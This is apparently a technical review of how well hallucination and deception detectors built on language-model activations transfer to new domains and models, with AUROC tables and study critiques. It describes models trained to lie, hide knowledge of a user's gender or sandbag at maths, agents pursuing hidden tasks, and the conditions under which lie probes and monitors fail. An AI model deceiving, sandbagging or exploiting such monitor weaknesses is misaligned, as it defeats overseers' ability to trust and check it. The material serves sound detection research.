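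The report should give every domain's result and highlight the worst one, because the mean can hide a failure. Suppose five domains give AUROCs of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55. The mean is 0.77, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.135. If these domains were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next domain would be

$$0.77 \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} = 0.77 \pm 2.78 \times 0.135 \times 1.095 = 0.77 \pm 0.41$$

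So the detector could rank cases anywhere from the wrong way round to perfectly. Adding thousands of cases to each domain wouldn't narrow this interval much, because the sample size for a claim about new domains is the number of domains tested.

The worst domain's measured score tends to be lower than its true value, because of the same selection effect that inflates the score of the best of many layers. If six domains all had a true AUROC of 0.75 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measured AUROC would average 0.69.

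Few published studies follow this procedure. Most train the detector on one domain and test it on another, which is a harder test because the training data has no variety of domains.

### What can change between domains

A detector can do worse on a new domain for several reasons, and they call for different remedies:

| What changes | Example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs: signals take different values, but the same values still imply the same risk | the new domain has few clear-cut cases | a refitted detector ranks cases no better than the frozen one |
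| The base rate: positives become rarer or more common, but look the same as before | 5% of answers are hallucinated instead of 40% | AUROC, TPR and FPR stay the same, but the probabilities are wrong |
| The relation between signals and label | low attention to the document indicates an error in one domain but not in the other | a refitted detector ranks cases much better than the frozen one |

A change in inputs can lower the AUROC even if the detector has the right formula. Suppose a detector uses one signal, $z$, and the log-odds of hallucination are $2z$ in both domains. If the standard deviation of $z$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the AUROC falls from about 0.86 to about 0.73, because more cases have similar values of $z$. Refitting can't fix this, so the developer needs better signals.

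The most useful diagnostic is to test the detector on the new domain both frozen and refitted. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression did clearly better on SQuAD when refitted there than when transferred from RAGTruth. The gap suggests that the relation between the signals and the labels changed, although it doesn't show why. If the new domain has only a few dozen labels, a low refit result is ambiguous because the detector may have had too little data.

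### A composite on new questions and in a new language

Alansari and colleagues ran the most detailed domain test of a composite detector. They used six models and three sets of short questions: TruthfulQA in English, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic collection that includes questions on culture, religion and mathematics. GPT-4o labelled the models' answers.

The detector reads three groups of signals:

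- **Hidden states.** For every second layer, it measures how much the activation differs from the one two layers later, using cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance (the amount of "moving" needed to turn one distribution into another).
- **Attention.** It makes the same two measurements on the attention weights.
- **Token probabilities.** It summarises the highest and lowest probability at each step, for example by how sharply they fluctuate from one token to the next.

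For a model with 32 layers, this gives about 75 numbers, which a small neural network combines into one score. The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the published AUROCs. The last column is the average for detectors trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean AUROC | Lowest and highest model | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
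| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.699 | 0.545–0.865 | 0.682 |
| HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.676 | 0.444–0.744 | 0.745 |
| English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.626 | 0.433–0.780 | 0.745 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.584 | 0.439–0.664 | 0.719 |
| English TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.650 | 0.577–0.756 | 0.682 |
| HalluScore | English TruthfulQA | 0.588 | 0.508–0.646 | 0.719 |

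On average, the detector's performance fell only slightly on new questions in the same language. It fell more when the language changed, even though the questions stayed the same and the researchers had rescaled the signals. For some models, the detector performed close to chance in both cases.

On HalluScore, the detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did slightly better than those trained on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to HalluScore's questions, which are harder and more ambiguous and so make for noisier training data. But the small number of truthful answers in HalluScore may matter more. The paper reports F1, a measure that combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct. For a detector that flags every answer, F1 depends only on the base rate, and several reported values are identical across six training runs, which suggests that these detectors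 flagged everything. The F1 for Phi-4-mini implies that its test set of 206 answers had 197 hallucinations and only 9 truthful answers. With so few truthful answers, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is 0.10, so this model's improvement from 0.570 to 0.718, one of the largest in the study, could easily be noise. The paper's error bars are much smaller because they measure only the variation between training runs.

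The F1 figures also imply that the base rate of hallucination differed between the datasets, at 94% of the Aya model's answers on HalluScore and 77% on Arabic TruthfulQA. The detector trained on HalluScore ranked the TruthfulQA answers fairly well (AUROC 0.720) but apparently flagged all of them as hallucinated.

To find out what each group of signals contributes, Alansari and colleagues retrained the detector on every subset of the three groups. This table shows how much higher the full detector's AUROC was on average:

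| Signals in the smaller detector | New questions | New language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden states | +0.041 | +0.049 | +0.059 |
| attention | +0.102 | −0.006 | +0.038 |
| token probabilities | +0.082 | +0.027 | +0.077 |
| hidden states and attention | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.021 |
| hidden states and token probabilities | +0.012 | +0.024 | +0.014 |
| attention and token probabilities | +0.027 | −0.032 | +0.024 |

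The single-group rows make the full detector look better than it is, because they use the same group for every model. A developer would choose the group that worked best for each model on the training dataset. Compared with this choice, the full detector gains only 0.020 on average over the twelve tests with new questions, and does worse in two of them. The average gain is about the same as the gains Liu and colleagues found on unfamiliar questions.

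The −0.032 in the last row comes entirely from one model, Silma. When Silma's detector moved from English to Arabic, attention and token probabilities together had an AUROC of 0.753. Hidden states alone had 0.324, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance, so they ranked the answers the wrong way round. All three groups together had 0.433. Hidden states had enough influence to ruin a combination that worked without them, and the developer could not have predicted this from the English results.

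### Hallucination neurons

Evidence from single-signal detectors covers many more domains. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied individual feed-forward neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that a very small share of these neurons predicts wrong answers to trivia questions. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied each neuron's activation by the strength of its outgoing connections, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, leaving a small set of predictive neurons.

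They trained one classifier per domain and model, and tested each on all six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the training domain and 0.563 on the others. The averages over the five models were:

| Test domain | Trained on this domain | Mean of the other five | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.536 | 0.470 | 0.601 |
| Law | 0.796 | 0.597 | 0.507 | 0.722 |
| Finance | 0.811 | 0.568 | 0.508 | 0.618 |
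| Science | 0.802 | 0.590 | 0.542 | 0.698 |
| Moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.574 | 0.508 | 0.634 |
| Vulnerable code | 0.585 | 0.515 | 0.494 | 0.530 |

Classifiers transferred best between law and science. For Mistral-7B, the classifier trained on law had an AUROC of 0.873 on science. At the other extreme, for Nemotron, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement. Some results are very uncertain, since the smallest test set had 26 cases.

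Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, and that the reversed results are a sign of "active interference" between domains. The first conclusion fits the data, but the tasks also differ in what counts as a hallucination. Choosing the wrong sentiment for a sentence of financial news is an error, but most people wouldn't call it a hallucination. The published results also can't rule out another explanation for the reversals. Whether code is vulnerable and whether an act is wrong are both yes-or-no questions. If a model answers "yes" too often about code, a classifier can predict its errors by recognising that answer. The same classifier would then rank answers backwards on moral questions, where "yes" might usually be right.

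The one causal experiment also did not support the idea of interference. Switching off the selected neurons in three models changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant.

### Deception probes under changes of style

A probe can also fail after a much smaller change than a new subject, such as a change in the style of the model's answers. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. On held-out questions, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every size. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a child's or a robot's. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion.

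Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data, and that larger models are not inherently harder to monitor. But the experiment with added styles also used a different layer of the largest model. The results for that model on the four unseen styles show how much this matters:

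| Training data | Layer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| neutral style only | 27 | 0.485 |
| neutral style only | 34 | 0.921 |
| neutral style and four others | 34 | 0.983 |

The varied data added 0.062. If nothing else differed between the experiments, most of the recovery came from changing the layer. The 4-billion-parameter model shows a similar jump, from 0.778 to 0.916, without any added styles, and the paper doesn't explain why. Both layers would have looked almost perfect on neutral questions, so the developer could only have learned which to use by testing on other styles. The choice of layer therefore belongs inside the leave-one-domain-out loop.

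It is also doubtful that the probes detect lying. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated these examples from honest answers as well as they separated actual lies, so they probably detect the instruction. Training on varied styles may have made them detect it more robustly.

Probes trained on one of Kumar's three deception datasets usually failed on the other two. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the six cross-dataset AUROCs average 0.418 in the main results and 0.602 in a follow-up meant to repeat them. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but both are far below the same-dataset result of 1.00. An informal replication with five smaller models and three other deception datasets found a similar drop. Its probes averaged AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on the dataset used for training and 0.468 over 30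 cross-dataset tests. The small models only read answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model, which may have made the task harder.

### Lie detectors without internal signals

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained a model to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Their detector did not read activations, so the results are not direct evidence about internal signals, but they address the same question of what a detector learns from a limited set of lies.

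The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, such as flattering a user or hiding an ability. In the main test, they trained Gemma 3 models on half the lie types and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than giving the untrained model a good prompt. Training transferred best between superficially similar settings. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters also recognised models that deliberately played chess badly, but one trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

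Poor labels may explain part of the failure. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. If the labels for different lie types contain different errors, even a good detector will appear to transfer badly.

### Two cases where transfer worked

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results. FIBS is a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, including games, role-play, long conversations and agents that misreport a tool's output. A transcript is positive if the model states something it must know to be false, usually because the context contradicts it. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

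The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had a normal task and, in some episodes, a hidden second task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tests, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The best language models that monitored the agents by reading the transcript had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

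A detector that responded only to the instruction would not perform this well, because steps that an agent took before it began the hidden task counted as negative even though the instruction was already in its prompt. However, the detector was not kept completely fixed, as the researchers used a more specific question on BashArena because the general one produced false alarms in long episodes. On SHADE-Arena, at least, the wording made little difference for larger models, changing the AUROC by at most 0.06 for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters.

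In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) improved transfer without adding data. They trained probes on role-play answers from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) and on two versions of the insider-trading scenario. They reduced the activations to 100 principal components and asked which of these a probe should use.

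With labels from the new dataset to guide the selection, 8 to 15 components were enough for good transfer. To find suitable components without such labels, they gave a language model the 16 role-play examples with the most extreme values on each component, and asked it to rate how well the contrast would generalise. It gave 19 components the highest score in both of two runs. The AUROCs were:

| Components in the probe | Insider trading, report to manager | Sandbagging |
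|---|---|---|
| whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100, with weights trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The bottom two rows are upper bounds, because an operator without labels couldn't build those probes. On the other insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the whole activation, so a large weight on the development data is a poor guide to which signals will work elsewhere.

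This result is promising, but it comes from one model and one training dataset. The researchers also chose the layer based on an earlier study, in which it had the best cross-domain performance.

### Varied data or more signals?

These results suggest that varied training data helps a detector more than additional signals do. The FIBS probes were trained on 28 families of data and transferred well, while most of the detectors that failed were trained on a single source. In *CrossHallu*, adding signals improved performance by about 0.02, and Yoo and Skapars got better transfer by giving the probe less information.

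The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as they increased the training data from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. But even their smallest samples drew equally on all 28 families, so the experiment measures the effect of quantity rather than variety. Their probes differ from the failed ones in other ways too. The models were much larger, the labels were cleaner, and the inserted question may have made the relevant information easier to read.

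However, Hopkins and colleagues found that combining several datasets did not help their detectors recognise new types of lie. This might be because the labels were noisy, because half of 12 settings was too few, or because training a whole model is more prone to learning surface features than fitting a probe. Kumar's varied styles did help, but only by 0.06 and only with new styles of the same task.

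Using more signals can also help. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe trained on the same data. The simplest averages linear probes from up to six layers, each reading a single token, so it is already an equal-weight composite. The two most complex combine information across layers and many tokens. On SHADE-Arena, the AUROCs of all four were within 0.05 of each other for most of the larger models, but for Kimi K3 the two most complex probes scored 0.98 and the simplest scored 0.89.

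A direct test would vary the number of training families and the number of signals while keeping the amount of data fixed. With 5,600 training transcripts, for example, a developer could take 200 from each of 28 families, 800 from each of 7, or all of them from one. On each training set, the developer would build detectors with one signal, three signals and all available signals, then test them on the same unseen domains. The developer would need to repeat this with many random draws of families, because a single family might happen to resemble a test domain.

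Until someone does this, varied data is still the better choice, because it is useful even if the explanation is wrong. A developer with data from only one domain can't run a leave-one-domain-out test.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

A detector with an AUROC of 0.210 ranks 79% of pairs the wrong way round. Reversing every score would raise the AUROC to 0.790, but that would not show that the detector works.

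An AUROC below 0.5 can occur by chance, so that is the first thing to check. Alansari and colleagues' full detector for Silma had an AUROC of 0.433 on 193 Arabic answers. The standard error for a detector with no ability to rank the answers would be about 0.04, so this result is consistent with chance. In the informal replication, probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on 932 sandbagging answers. The standard error there is about 0.02, so those reversals are too large to be due to chance.

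If a reversal is real, the scores contain information about the label in the new domain, but with the opposite meaning. The detector may have learned a shortcut, such as a preference for "yes" answers, whose relationship to the label is reversed there. In a composite, one group of signals may have reversed while the others still work, as happened with Silma. Reversing the whole score would then also reverse the signals that still work.

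Reversing the detector's sign after seeing the test result is refitting, even though it changes only one bit, because the developer has used the test labels to choose between two detectors. Reporting the better one guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5, and with 20 positive and 20 negative cases, a useless detector would average 0.57. The reversed detector would also fail in its original domain, where an AUROC of 0.95 would become 0.05, so the operator would need to know which domain each case came from to choose the right sign.

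The correct sign can also depend on details of the detector. With Llama-3.1-8B, Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 when transferring from role-play to sandbagging at layer 15. The informal replication used the same model and apparently the same datasets, but read a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, and got 0.157. A developer who learned from the replication to reverse the score would be wrong to do so in Yoo and Skapars's experiment.

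Before testing, a developer can fit each signal separately in every development domain to check whether it changes direction between them. A signal that does is a poor candidate for a detector that has to work in new domains. Dropping it is part of building the detector, so it has to happen inside the leave-one-domain-out loop, without using data from the held-out domain.

If the reversal appears only in the final test, the developer should report the AUROC as it is, below 0.5. The developer can then label some cases from the new domain, refit the sign or the whole detector on them, and test the refitted detector on the remaining cases. When the reversal is strong, ten positives and ten negatives are usually enough to determine the sign. This second result counts as refit transfer, and the original sign may be correct again in the next new domain.

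## Testing on models the detector has not seen

A detector that passes every domain test may still have been tested on only one model. Before using it on a second model, a developer first has to find out whether it can be applied there at all.

### Why directions don't carry over

A probe's weights work only if each number in the activation keeps the same meaning, and those meanings differ between independently trained models. Suppose activations had just two numbers, and model A represented "the document does not support this" with a high first number. Model B could represent it with a high second number and work equally well, because its later layers would have learned to use that number instead. A probe fitted on A with weights (1, 0) would measure something unrelated in B.

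The same holds for thousands of numbers. Rotate every activation $h$ by a matrix $Q$, and rotate every weight vector $w$ that reads it in the same way. All the products stay the same:

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$$

The rotated model behaves exactly like the original, apart from some details of how models normalise their activations. Training therefore does little to favour one orientation over another, and the random starting weights largely determine which one the model ends up with.

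As noted earlier, a composite of scalar signals such as entropy and attention shares avoids this problem, but the signals can still differ between models in scale and in the layer where they work best. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, measured both for probes that tell empathic text from purely task-focused text. The last column shows how far apart the two kinds of text were, on average, along the probe's direction:

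| Model | Best layer | AUROC at layer 8 | Separation at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 12 | 0.991 | 5.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.791 | 7.84 |
| Dolphin (based on Llama-3.1-8B) | 8 and 12 | 0.996 | 0.99 |

Each AUROC comes from only 30 texts, so small differences may be due to chance, but the detector probably works less well on Qwen at layer 8 than at layer 16, where its AUROC was 1.000. A developer who chose layer 8 for Qwen because it worked in the other two models would have built a much weaker detector.

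If a signal is higher by the same amount in every text, the threshold will be wrong but the ranking of texts will stay the same, as with the higher bias of the invented score B. If the signal's spread changes, the ranking can change too. In the earlier three-signal example, entropy has a standard deviation of 0.4. If it were 0.1 in a new model, the old formula would give entropy a quarter of its intended influence. Rescaling the signals for each model can correct both problems.

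Rescaling a signal can't help if its meaning has changed. For example, a model trained to sound confident may have low entropy even when it is wrong, in which case low entropy is no longer a sign of a reliable answer.

### Three designs

Developers can handle a new model in three ways:

| Design | What stays the same | What the new model has to supply | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
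| Frozen transfer | the whole detector | at most some unlabelled texts | this detector works on the new model |
| Refit transfer | the building procedure | labelled examples | the procedure works on the new model |
| Fixed observer | the detector and the model whose activations it reads | finished text | this detector works on text by the new model |

In the fixed-observer design, a separate model reads the finished text, and the detector measures that model's internal signals. The coordinates of those signals stay the same even when the model that wrote the text changes.

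### Angles to shared examples

Frozen transfer of a probe requires coordinates that mean the same thing in both models. Bakker and Louizos construct them from the reference texts mentioned earlier, called anchors:

1. They draw 300 anchors at random from the training data (600 for the safety tests).
2. Each model processes the anchors once. At the last token of the prompt, they join the activations from all layers into one long list, which has 131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.
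3. They process each new text in the same way and compute the angle between its list $u$ and each anchor's list $v$:

$$s(u,v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

4. They train a logistic regression on these 300 angles, using labels from one model.
5. They apply it unchanged, including its means and standard deviations, to the 300 angles from another model.

Rotating all of a model's activations together, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the angles between them. So if two models organise the anchors in a similar way, angle 17 means roughly the same in both. Joining all the layers also means the developer doesn't have to match one model's layers to the other's.

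Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B make a useful test because both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can be run on the other. Bakker and Louizos used six sets of multiple-choice questions to train probes on each model, predicting either the option the model would choose or the correct option, and then tested them on the other model. The 24 ordinary probes had a mean AUROC of 0.480 on the other model, compared with 0.940 with anchors.

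The individual results for ordinary probes ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. A direction that is meaningless in the new model can still separate the classes by chance, or rank them backwards, so a good result from one pair of models would be weak evidence.

The mean AUROC of 0.940 averages results from two tasks. Anchored probes predicted the model's own choice almost perfectly, with a mean of 0.993. They predicted the correct option less well, with a mean of 0.887 and a low of 0.629 on TruthfulQA.

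Even the harder task may overstate how well the method works. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its choice is almost always the correct option. A probe that detected only the model's choice would have an AUROC about equal to the model's accuracy. For the six models in the main tests, average accuracy on two-option questions was 96% on SciQ (science questions), 87% on MMLU and 69% on TruthfulQA. The transferred probes had average AUROCs of 0.992, 0.959 and 0.725 on the same datasets. These are somewhat higher than the accuracies, perhaps because the probes also detected how strongly the model preferred its answer, but the probes did best on the datasets where the models' choices were most often correct.

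A test on three sizes of Llama fits this explanation. A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of only 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70-billion one. We would expect this if the probe reads the model's preferred answer, because the larger model is right far more often. Bakker and Louizos suggest instead that the small model's features remain predictive in larger models. The difference matters for hallucination detection because the detector has to find cases where the model's choice is wrong.

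In the safety tests, which don't have this ambiguity, the probe predicted whether another model, Llama Guard, would label an answer unsafe. Transfer reduced the mean AUROC from 0.949 to 0.811 on one set of prompts, BeaverTails, and from 0.875 to 0.816 on another, Toxic-chat. The loss was larger at a fixed FPR of 10%, where the TPR fell from 82% to 55% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 48% on Toxic-chat. The results also depended on the direction of transfer, since on BeaverTails the AUROC was 0.829 for a probe moved from Llama to Mistral but 0.429 for one moved from Mistral to Llama.

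The most demanding tests used three model families that had played no part in choosing the probes. For each test, Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that had transferred best among the original models, so no labels from the new family entered the choice. Each cell shows the AUROC of this frozen probe, followed by that of a probe trained on the new model:

| Test | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
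|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, six trivia datasets | 0.902 / 0.926 | 0.936 / 0.955 | 0.944 / 0.959 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.876 / 0.896 | 0.726 / 0.869 | 0.669 / 0.731 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | – | – | 0.524 / 0.787 |

Two of the low frozen results have different causes. On Toxic-chat, GPT-OSS was difficult even for a probe trained on it, so most of the shortfall isn't due to transfer. On the maths problems, a refitted probe worked fairly well and the frozen one was near chance. GPT-OSS does contain the information, but the rule learned on other models doesn't extract it. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Bakker and Louizos mention this as one possible reason for the failure. (They also tested BeaverTails, but the new models gave so few unsafe answers that each test set of 200 had about 2 to 10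 positives.)

All of these results are for single probes, not composites.

### Learned maps between models

A developer can also learn a map that converts one model's activations into another's coordinates. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for two sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models. They mapped activations from the 160-million-parameter model into the coordinates of the 70-million-parameter model, then applied probes already trained on the smaller model. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. The two models share an architecture and training data, which makes the task much easier than mapping between families.

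The map is also a fitted part of the detector, so it can overfit. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) used linear maps to connect five models from different developers. The researchers fitted the largest maps, which had 2,048 × 2,048 weights, on 128 short texts. Each of the 2,048 output numbers had 2,048 weights to fit from 128 examples, so infinitely many maps could reproduce the examples exactly.

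Gabriel and colleagues tested the maps by converting a held-out text's activation from one model to the other and checking whether its nearest neighbour there, among 32 held-out texts, was the same text. At the final layer, this succeeded 82% of the time on one set of texts and 85% on another, compared with 3% by chance. The success rates rose to 91% and 93% with a more constrained method, which reduced each activation to 100 numbers and then allowed only a rotation, which has 4,950 free parameters.

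The constrained method usually fails in middle layers, which is a serious weakness because detectors often read those layers. It succeeded there only 26% to 40% of the time, compared with 56% to 67% for the unconstrained maps. It also matched 90% of commands and plain lists but only 30% of mathematical expressions. Each type had ten texts, and the rate expected by chance was 10%.

Gabriel and colleagues did not transfer a detector, and one could still fail when used with a map that passes their test. A map can match a text to itself among 32 candidates by preserving only the main differences between texts. With the standard least-squares solution, every converted activation is also a weighted combination of the target model's activations on the 128 texts used to fit the map. If none of those texts contained a lie, for example, the conversion could easily lose whatever distinguishes lying.

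The texts used to fit a map are therefore development data, even without labels. They should cover the kinds of text the detector will be used on and exclude the test texts. Gabriel and colleagues found a small leak of this kind in an early version of their own work, which had used all the texts, including the test texts, to fit the reduction to 100 numbers. The leak raised the success rate by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

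### Separate probes that disagree

Refitting on each model avoids the coordinate problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting detectors measure the same thing. Cadile, for example, trained a separate empathy probe for each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts, each with one empathic and one task-focused version. Each probe was trained on 35 pairs, and the best layers had AUROCs of 0.996 to 1.00 on the other 15.

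Cadile then used 12 new texts written by Phi-3 and rated for empathy on a scale from 0 to 2. All three models' probes scored these texts:

| Probe | Correlation with the ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.91 |
| Dolphin | 0.18 | −0.44 to 0.68 |
| Qwen | −0.06 | −0.61 to 0.53 |

Cadile attributes the disagreement to the three models' different coordinates. That can't be the direct cause, because each probe read activations from the model it was trained on. The probes may have learned different features that each separated the original pairs. Those pairs came from only five scenarios, and the prompts explicitly asked for one style or the other. They were also easy to separate, since 5% of random directions in Phi-3 had an AUROC of about 0.86 or more.

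The disagreement is uncertain because there were only 12 texts and the intervals overlap widely. Phi-3's probe also had the advantage of being tested on text that Phi-3 wrote, and its correlation comes from layer 8, although layer 12 did better on the held-out pairs. The study still shows why near-perfect results within each model are not enough. A developer who refits a detector for several models should also run all the versions on one shared set of new, labelled texts.

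### One observer for many writers

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) instead uses one frozen observer model to read every finished answer, along with its source document and question. The observer generates no text. The detector averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens, reduces the result to 512 numbers, and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that the document doesn't support the answer. The composite that Singh and colleagues built on small reader models has the same basic design.

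The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others. With four different observers, each with its own probe, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. The best observer, Qwen2.5-14B, gave these results for the six models that wrote the answers:

| Writer | Hallucination rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
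| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |

The average over writers is 0.857, lower than the pooled 0.894, because pooling raises the score of a detector that recognises which writers hallucinate most, as pooling across tasks did for ReDeEP. Even so, the design works on GPT-4, which a probe on the writer cannot do because GPT-4's activations are not public.

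All six models that wrote the test answers also wrote training answers, so the table doesn't test the probe on an unseen model. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore refitted the probe with one model left out at a time. Because all six models in RAGTruth answer the same prompts, the training data would still have included the test prompts, with answers from the other five models, so they kept the test prompts out of the training data too. Leaving out a model then changed the AUROC by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual models.

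This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on having seen a particular model's answers, but weaker evidence that it would work on a new model family. Three of the six models are sizes of Llama-2. With Llama-2-13B left out, the probe still trained on answers from the other two sizes, and with GPT-4 left out, it still trained on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. Only the test on Mistral left out a whole family. All six models also date from 2023, and newer models may make different kinds of mistakes.

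The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, F1 was 0.763 over all answers but about 0.40 for each of the two GPT models, which hallucinate much less often.

A probe fitted to a fixed observer works with that observer at one layer, and Rathmayr and colleagues don't expect it to transfer to another observer. During development, they accidentally loaded an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used to fit the probe, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A locked detector of this kind therefore has to include the exact observer, its precision and the template used to give it the text.

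A more basic limit is that the observer's score depends only on the text. The text may be enough to judge whether a document supports an answer, but whether an answer is deceptive also depends on what the writer believes. If two models state the same falsehood in the same words and context, one by mistake and the other as a lie, the observer gives both the same score.

Rathmayr and colleagues also combined their probe with a detector that reads only text. The text detector alone had an AUROC of 0.864, and a weighted average of the two scores had 0.9240. They chose the weight on the test data, but this hardly mattered, because equal weights gave 0.9236. This simple composite gained more than most of the composites discussed earlier, probably because its two parts get their information in very different ways.

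### Models trained to lie

A detector may also fail on a model whose architecture is familiar but whose training has given it a new behaviour. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?* (2026), tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They compared four lie detectors:

- a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning and judges whether it is lying
- a classifier that asks unrelated follow-up questions and uses the output probabilities of the answers
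- a probe on activations, based on the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues
- a new probe, called Did-You-Lie, which reads activations after the model has been asked whether it lied

In the first part of the study, prompts gave 31 open models a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role or a direct instruction. The models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the questions were ones they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between a detector's performance and a general index of model capability.

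For the second part, the researchers trained 13 models to lie. They first reviewed seven existing groups of such models, and *Did you lie?* reports limited evidence that most of these models believed their supposed lies were false. A model trained to call the sky green, for example, may have come to believe it. The new models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, state the hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One type works out the user's gender and uses it, but denies knowing it when asked. Another deliberately does badly at maths.

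A model can also reason out of habit, without holding the belief, so the researchers tested for the belief with new tasks where it was relevant but not asked about. The models with the gender secret acted on it in 60% to 78% of these tasks, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of negatives that the detector correctly leaves alone, where 0.5 is chance. On prompted lies by the same base models, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had medians between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, the medians were:

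| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge of written reasoning | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's result is partly an artefact of selecting models whose reasoning revealed the belief. A model that concealed its belief in its reasoning as well would have failed their check.

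The drop could come from the training or from the unfamiliar type of lie. To separate the two, the researchers also used prompts to produce the gender secret in models without that training. The older probe and the unrelated questions failed there too, so the type of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe still worked on the prompted version and failed only when training had produced the behaviour, so training must have changed something that this probe relied on.

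A test on many models can miss this failure if every lie in it comes from a prompt. The 13 trained models are also a small sample, since they come from two closely related base models and cover three types of behaviour. They show that such failures happen, but not how common they are in other model families.

### Leave-one-family-out testing

To estimate how well a detector transfers to a new family, a developer has to leave out whole families. The procedure is the same as for leave-one-domain-out testing, with families in place of domains and three additions:

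- Group the models by origin. All sizes go together, along with fine-tuned versions and models trained mainly on another model's outputs.
- Set aside a share of the prompts along with each family, so that the test answers come from both a new family and new prompts.
- Score every model in the family set aside, average the results within the family, and report the worst model separately.

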